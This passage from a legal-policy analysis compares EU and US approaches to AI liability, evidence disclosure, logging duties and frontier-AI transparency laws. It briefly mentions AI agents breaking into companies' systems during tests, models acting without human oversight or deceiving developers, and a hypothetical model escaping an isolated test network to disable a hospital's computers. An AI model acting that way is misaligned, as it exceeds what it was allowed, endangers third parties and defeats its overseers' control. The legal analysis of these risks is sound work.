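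Parliament's plan had the same weakness as Germany's strict liability for the keepers of cars, because the developer, not the operator, decides what the system records. The plan would have required producers to give information to operators and injured people, but this would have helped little if the information didn't exist.

### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's milder proposal, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have kept each country's negligence rules and changed only how claimants could prove their case. Its disclosure rules would have applied to high-risk systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as medical devices, hiring and credit scoring.

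Someone who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them would first ask its developer or user for the evidence. If the company refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing. They would have to present enough facts to make a claim plausible, and the judge could order only what was necessary and proportionate. Once a suit had begun, the judge could also order the company to preserve evidence. If the claimant had tried everything reasonable to get the evidence from the defendant, the judge could then order a company that was not being sued to disclose it.

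If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the judge would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption. The claimant would not have to show that the defendant withheld or lost the evidence on purpose, which American federal courts require for their harshest measures.

A second presumption concerned causation. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output (or its failure to produce one) if three conditions held:

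- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The duty breached had to be one directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

Suppose a developer trained a hospital's triage system on poor data, and the system wrongly told staff that a patient could wait. The patient would have to prove that the data was poor and that the output had caused the injury. The court would presume only that the poor data had led to the wrong output. That presumption would not help someone who could not show that any particular model was involved.

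For the developers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault. These included poor training data, insufficient accuracy and a failure to correct known problems, but not a failure to keep logs. The proposal also stated that failing to file required documents would not trigger the presumption of causation in an injury claim. A developer could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. The proposal therefore rewarded good records more clearly than it penalised missing ones.

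Chung and colleagues saw this exception as a reason for companies to avoid black-box models and publish detailed explanations, possibly with their data sets. They overstated the pressure by writing that the presumption would always apply to high-risk systems unless the exception applied, when the claimant would first have had to establish fault. A company might also have qualified for the exception with logs and test reports, without explaining the model's inner workings.

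### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission received 233 responses to a public consultation that closed in January 2022. Members of the public, consumer groups and academics strongly supported both easing the burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. They, especially the smaller companies, were more willing to accept an easier burden of proof, but warned against shifting the whole burden to the defendant. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and deferred strict liability to a review planned for five years after the law took effect. It reasoned that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on sale.

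At the time, the Commission presented the proposal as good for business. In a 2020 survey, 43% of European companies that planned to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle. Commission staff revised the proposal in 2024 to match the final AI Act (Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024)).

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both reasons are plausible, because the revised product liability directive had already passed and governments showed little enthusiasm for a second liability law. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who was steering the proposal through Parliament,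 opposed the withdrawal.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act is meant to prevent harm, not to compensate its victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal has left.

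One of those gaps concerns testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants companies to be liable for harm they cause while building and testing their models. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested something similar for developers of models that can launch cyberattacks on their own.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union did pass *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive and expressly includes software. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company cannot exclude its liability by contract, so a disclaimer in a chatbot's terms of use would not protect the chatbot's maker.

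Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued and presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". As in the withdrawn proposal, disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. A defendant can also request evidence it needs from the claimant, so a chatbot maker might obtain a family's messages.

The judge can also require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers writing on a blog for defendants in product cases, warn that companies may have to compile or classify material instead of just handing over existing documents. In Florida, a judge with this power could have dealt quickly with the 123,000 pages that Tesla had stripped of their file names.

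Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

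If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

A further presumption covers technical complexity. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them after disclosure. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that guide judges, give machine learning as an example of complex technology and say that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove.

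How much this presumption helps claimants depends on the country's standard of proof. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so a claimant there gains a lot from having to show only that a defect is likely. In Ireland, a fact ordinarily has to be only more likely than not, so a claimant who can show a likely defect has nearly proved it already. The presumption would help there mainly when the claimant can show either the defect or the causal link but not both.

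The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Article 11 also gives it a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product or while it still controlled it. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 version of this defence depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the producer knew. A developer therefore gains nothing under this defence by declining to run a known test. Once one laboratory publishes a way to detect a fault, its rivals will also struggle to argue that the fault was undiscoverable.

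Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They cannot do so if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that can update its product therefore has a reason to watch for faults after release, which usually requires keeping logs.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover someone unfairly refused a loan by a lender's model. The AI Liability Directive would have covered any damage that national law recognised, including damage to companies.

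The break-ins of summer 2026 also seem to fall outside it. The victims were organisations, and a developer has a defence if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service.

Liability claims over chatbots may depend heavily on a recital stating that information is not a product. A bereaved family in Europe might therefore have to base its case on the app's design rather than on what the chatbot wrote. The American judge in Megan Garcia's case drew a similar distinction.

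### Which countries are ready

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording covered products marketed after 9 December, while the old law covered only those marketed before 9 December. Neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself, so the EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Many member states will miss the deadline. Lanphear and colleagues found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by September. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

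Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software maker. Austria closed a consultation on its draft in November, but its government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

An injured person generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a company. If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, its judges should interpret existing law to match the directive as far as possible, but they may be unable to read a new presumption into a statute that plainly puts the burden of proof on the claimant.

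The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive permits this, since it generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence based on scientific knowledge, as the directive allows.

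### The AI Act's duties to keep logs

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose makes that appropriate. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, for ten years after release.

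The Act contains much less on explanations. It entitles people to an explanation, from the organisation using a high-risk system, of the part the system played in certain decisions about them. The explanation need not describe how the model works internally.

Developers were due to meet the logging and documentation duties from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

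A breach of these duties can support a claim for damages under the new product liability law. According to the recitals, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. This presumption is close to what the expert group wanted in 2019, but it applies only where another law requires the log. Until August 2028, a manufacturer whose medical device records nothing will not breach the AI Act's logging duty, although rules on medical devices may require some records.

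Many important systems have no such duty under the AI Act. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not high-risk, and the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle rules. Those rules require a crash recorder in every new car sold in the EU since July 2024, and the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires a log of whether the driver or the system was in control. A manufacturer that left out the recorder or the log could face a presumption of defect.

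A company may also be allowed to delete the log after six months, long before the time to sue runs out. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but generally must do so within ten years of the product's release (25 years if the injury is slow to appear). Someone who learns after a year that an AI system misread their scan could still have plenty of time to sue but no log, though the developer's test reports should still exist.

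### One accident under three laws

A hypothetical accident illustrates how the three liability laws differ. A woman's insulin pump uses a neural network to set her doses. One night she receives far too much insulin and suffers brain damage. A blood test proves the overdose, but the manufacturer suggests that she ordered the dose herself. The pump's log would show her glucose readings, each dose, and whether she or the software ordered it. In this example, the AI Act's duties already apply, and the log, if it exists, shows that the software ordered the dose while her glucose was falling.

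| Law | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | She must prove a defect and the causal link. The log does most of this, if national procedure lets her obtain it. | She has the same burden and will probably lose unless other evidence points to the software. |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | The log proves that the software's dose injured her. She must also prove that the manufacturer breached a listed duty. | She must still prove that the software ordered the dose, and will probably lose even if she proves a breach. |
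| 2024 directive | She must make her claim plausible to obtain the log, which then proves most of her case. | The manufacturer may have to disprove a defect, depending on why the log is missing. |

Even under the 1985 directive, a claim can succeed without a log. In a 2017 vaccine case, the Court of Justice ruled that national judges may infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but may not presume them automatically whenever certain facts are present. The woman might succeed if, for example, the pump's maker had received many similar complaints.

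The withdrawn proposal would have helped her less than its reputation suggests. If the manufacturer had the log and defied an order to disclose it, the court would have presumed that the manufacturer had breached a duty, but she would still have had to prove that the software's output caused her injury, which is what the missing log would have shown. A judge might well have inferred causation under national law, but the proposal did not require it.

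Under the 2024 directive, if the manufacturer has the log and fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court would probably also presume that the defect caused the brain damage, because brain damage from an overdose is typical of a defective insulin pump.

If the manufacturer never built in the logging that the AI Act requires, the court should again presume a defect. Causation is less certain if the missing log is the only defect, because a missing log does not typically cause an overdose. A judge would have to decide whether to presume that the dosing software was also defective or leave the woman to rely on the rule about technical complexity.

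If the manufacturer lawfully deleted the log after seven months, there is no automatic presumption. She would have to persuade the judge that proof was excessively difficult and that a defect or causal link was likely. The blood test supports her, but it is equally consistent with a dose she ordered by hand.

### How far the presumptions reward legibility

The new law most clearly affects companies that have evidence and withhold it. In the earlier model of log-keeping, a presumption raises a company's chance of losing without a log. The claimant also doesn't have to prove bad intent. In *Benavides*, an American judge treated Tesla's failure to produce the crash snapshot as negligent and ordered the company to pay costs. A European court applying the new law could have presumed from the same failure that the car was defective. But the presumption depends on showing that the company had the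 evidence, and in *Benavides* that required a hacker's help.

Article 9 also requires disclosure only from the defendant. If a patient sues the manufacturer of a diagnostic system, for example, the hospital may hold the logs. The withdrawn proposal would have let courts order disclosure from third parties like the hospital, but the new directive leaves such orders to national procedure.

The plausibility requirement excludes people who have little evidence. It protects companies from speculative requests for their files, and it should be easy to meet after a car crash or an insulin overdose. It is harder to meet for someone who only suspects that a model contributed to a late diagnosis. Under the withdrawn proposal, that person could have asked a court for evidence before deciding whether to sue. Now they generally have to sue first, unless national law allows earlier disclosure. In many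 European countries, they would have to pay much of the other side's legal costs if they lost.

Judges must take trade secrets into account when deciding what disclosure is proportionate, but companies have no automatic right to withhold them. The court can order disclosure and limit who sees the material, as an American court did with Toyota's source code. Restricted disclosure makes the system legible to the judge and a few experts, but the next injured person may have to seek disclosure again.

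A manufacturer might also try to rebut a presumption with test results alone. Suppose the pump's maker has no log of the accident but can show that its software orders a dangerous dose only once in a million nights. The court already knows that an overdose occurred, so it needs to compare the possible causes. If users order such a dose by mistake once in four million nights, the software is responsible for 80% of these accidents, and the test results would support the woman's case.

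Test results are better evidence on whether the pump is defective at all, since that depends on how safe its design is in general. The directive doesn't specify what is enough to rebut a presumption. If judges readily accept general test results, manufacturers will have a strong reason to keep development records but less reason to log individual events. If judges insist on evidence about the particular night, manufacturers will need event logs.

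Neither approach gives developers much reason to make their models interpretable. An explanation of how the model behaved could make proof less difficult for the claimant, which would help the manufacturer argue that the presumption for complex cases should not apply. But the explanation might also reveal a defect. A manufacturer confident in its product would therefore gain more from providing one than a manufacturer with a defect to hide, though either might find it cheaper to rely on its tests.

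No court has yet applied the new presumptions to an AI system. The old law will still govern products marketed before 9 December 2026, and judges may disagree about when an updated model counts as a new product. Product liability suits have been rare in Europe, so the first appeal rulings on AI may take years. Researchers should find those rulings more easily than American settlements, because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and the Commission must collect them in a public database.

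## American laws and bills that link liability to disclosure

American legislators have mostly tried ways other than presumptions to get information from AI developers. Some bills would protect a developer from lawsuits if it publishes documents about its model or lets a private body inspect it. Ramakrishnan has instead suggested extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm or to disclose it. California and New York require large developers to publish and report certain information whether or not anyone sues.

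Only the California and New York measures in this table have passed. The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Records it mainly reaches | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Bill in a Senate committee | Published summaries of development records | Nobody before a lawsuit |
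| SB 813 | California bill that did not pass in 2025 | Whatever the certifier asks to see | A private certifier |
| Ramakrishnan's penalties | Academic proposal | Incident findings and outside audits | A court, after the claimant has won |
| SB 53 | In force in California | Published summaries and incident reports | The state, without routine audits |
| RAISE Act | Signed in New York, applies from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The state, through a new office |
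| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Whatever discovery produces | The claimant's lawyers and experts |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Development records and the model itself | Government evaluators |

### Protection in return for documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. The shield would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI system to serve a client and the system makes an error.

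To qualify for the shield, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the system, and keep both up to date. A model card summarises what a model is for and how it performed in tests. A model specification sets out how the developer has told the model to behave. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the system's limitations and the ways it can fail (PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*). The shield would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

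In the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denies that the bill grants blanket immunity. Professionals would get the information they need to choose their tools and would remain responsible for the advice they give. This is reasonable when a professional can check the output, as a lawyer can look up a case the system cites, but less reasonable when a diagnostic system gives no reasons. A doctor may learn from a model card how often such a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

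The bill would give the public a summary, but it would also make the underlying records harder for injured patients to get. If a system recommends ten times the right dose and the doctor follows it, the patient can currently try to sue both the doctor and the developer, and a suit against the developer opens its internal test results to discovery. If the developer were immune, the patient could still subpoena it, but judges are generally more protective of companies that aren't parties to the case. Few patients ever sue, though, and a model card is available to every hospital before anyone gets hurt.

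Nobody would check the documents until a developer claimed immunity, when a judge would examine them. A card could be truthful and still contain little more than a statement that the system sometimes makes mistakes in complicated cases. A developer can describe only the failures it has found, so one that tested very little could publish a short list and keep its protection, unless a court considered so little testing reckless.

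Compliance with the bill is voluntary, so a developer could keep its documents secret and accept the risk of lawsuits. A company that expects many claims would gain the most from immunity, so it would have a strong reason to publish even poor test results. That would be good for legibility, but the company would also escape paying for the errors those results predict.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have tied liability protection to inspection. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have had its own plan for assessing and reducing serious risks. Developers of certified models would have had protection in suits over personal injury and property damage. In one version of the bill, that protection was a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

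A certifier could ask for full test reports, rerun the tests and change its standards faster than a legislature could. A good certifier would reject an empty model card. But developers would choose their certifiers and presumably pay them, so certifiers might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could withdraw a lax certifier's approval, though perhaps only after an accident had revealed the problem.

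Finding independent certifiers would be hard as well. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities, and make up most of their staff. Many of these people probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. A law could guarantee that access, but it couldn't easily create experts with no ties to the industry.

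### Penalties for silence

Ramakrishnan sets out four changes that legislatures might consider. All of them apply only after a developer has wrongfully caused harm.

- A developer would owe extra damages if it had not discovered the harmful incident and disclosed it to the public or the government. In a milder version, it would owe them only if it had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would owe extra damages if it had not employed competent and credibly independent outsiders to look periodically for risks of that kind.
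- If the harm was catastrophic and the developer had employed no such outsiders, its officers and directors would have to compensate the victims personally.
- Extra damages, personal liability or both would follow a catastrophe if a comparable developer used a safety precaution that this one lacked, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm.

The first two penalties address a weakness of the RISE Act, because a developer that never looked for problems could not use its ignorance as an excuse. But the penalties would have to be large. Suppose a developer discovers that its system has injured someone who does not know the cause. With the figures from the earlier logging model, it expects to pay $9 million if it discloses the incident and $2 million if it stays silent, because the victim then has only a 20% chance of winning $10 million. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the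 extra damages exceed $35 million. If the victim's chance is 5%, the extra damages must exceed $170 million, or 17 times the compensation.

The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation are rarely constitutional. Ramakrishnan also allows for a fixed penalty payable to the government, which might avoid that limit.

The penalties for having no outside investigators would mainly produce development records, such as audit reports. Courts would have to decide whether an auditor was competent and independent, and a developer might satisfy a careless court by hiring a friendly firm to ask easy questions. The federal government is already pressing for audits by other means. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external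 safety auditors.

The fourth proposal would make each developer's precautions a benchmark for the others. A developer would have good reason to study its rivals' safety documents, but less reason to publish its own if it did not want the whole industry held to an expensive standard.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough. Courts award extra damages only after a claimant has won, so a developer can still gain by never creating the evidence that would prove causation. Society also relies on developers to research the most severe risks, such as AI systems escaping human control, and a penalty after a catastrophe may come too late.

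A developer that already faces bankruptcy may become more reckless. Suppose it has $5 billion in assets and expects to lose a suit for $8 billion. It could rush out a new model with a 30% chance of earning $10 billion and a 70% chance of causing another $6 billion of damage. Its shareholders lose everything if it does nothing, but releasing the model gives them a 30% chance of keeping $7 billion, even though the release costs society $1.2 billion on average. Personal liability might restrain the directors, but they could not pay for such a disaster either.

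In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. The new article calls for regulation alongside negligence liability because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a company must:

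- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of those risks and the part outside evaluators played;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
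- regularly send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

The law defines these risks narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did them. One teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is far below the threshold. The break-ins of summer 2026 may not have met the law's separate definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly depends on physical injury or on a model deceiving its developer.

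SB 53 therefore covers summaries of development records and short accounts of some incidents. It does not require companies to log what their models do or to explain individual outputs. But a company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years, so claimants can request it in discovery.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, and no outsider has to audit the documents. Employees who work on serious safety risks are probably a better check. The law protects them from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities, much as aviation protects pilots who report errors.

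A company could still comply by publishing documents with little substance. The framework must cover a list of topics, but the company chooses its own tests and decides when a risk is too high. Because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise only to consider a precaution, not to take it. Whether such documents are enough will depend largely on how strictly California interprets the requirements. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

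New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for years. This requirement, which California lacks, would have made an uninformative summary much easier to expose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

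DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 whose wording could override both laws and a third state law on frontier developers.

### How the documents could help a claimant

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test dangerous hacking abilities only on an isolated network, but somebody leaves the network connected to the internet during a test. The model shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the patient's family sued for negligence, the framework would show that the company had foreseen the danger and knew of a precaution against it. The family could also cite rival companies' frameworks to show that the industry regarded isolation as normal practice.

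If the company broke its own framework, that might matter even more, because SB 53 requires it to follow the framework, and violating a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence. But van der Merwe and colleagues note in Lawfare that this applies only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the company would reply that SB 53 is about disasters with more than 50 victims. A judge might accept that argument and still let the jury consider the framework as ordinary evidence.

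Such a document can also help the company. If the company had isolated the network as promised and the model escaped through an unknown flaw, the framework and the test records would be good evidence of reasonable care.

If the hospital lost only money, the documents might not help it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, leaving the owner to pay for an investigation and better security. Existing tort law generally gives that owner no remedy.

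### Liability bills and government evaluators

Several federal proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid this liability.

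The bill would settle whether software is a product, a question Judge Conway answered only in part in Megan Garcia's case. It relies on discovery to bring out information, and discovery could reach any of the three kinds of record if the developer had created them. The bill imposes no disclosure duty, so a developer that kept very few records would not be breaching one.

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them.

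The SAFE AI Act combines liability with inspection. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026. It included safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and left states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft text followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

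Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three current bills on frontier AI. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. The other two bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would leave the checking to independent verification organisations, much as SB 813 would have.

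An evaluator inside the company could compare the company's safety summary with the raw results and run a test the company had left out. Uninformative documents would then be much less useful to a developer than they are under SB 53. With access to the model, evaluators could also produce their own explanations of its behaviour, which no other measure provides for. But this would make the model legible to the government, and an injured person would benefit only if the evaluators' findings were public or open to discovery.

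The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts read this as strict liability, a company hacked by an AI agent would not need to prove that the developer was careless, but it would still need to prove which model did it. The developer would want logs if they showed that a user had ordered the attack, but would be better off without them if they showed that its agent had acted alone.

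Anthropic and others disclosed their break-ins in 2026, when it was doubtful that they were liable for them. If companies had to pay damages every time they disclosed a break-in, fewer would do so voluntarily, and the draft's incident reporting and inspections would have to replace voluntary disclosure. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the liability rule took effect before the inspections began, developers would have more reason to stay silent at a time when nobody was in a position to notice.
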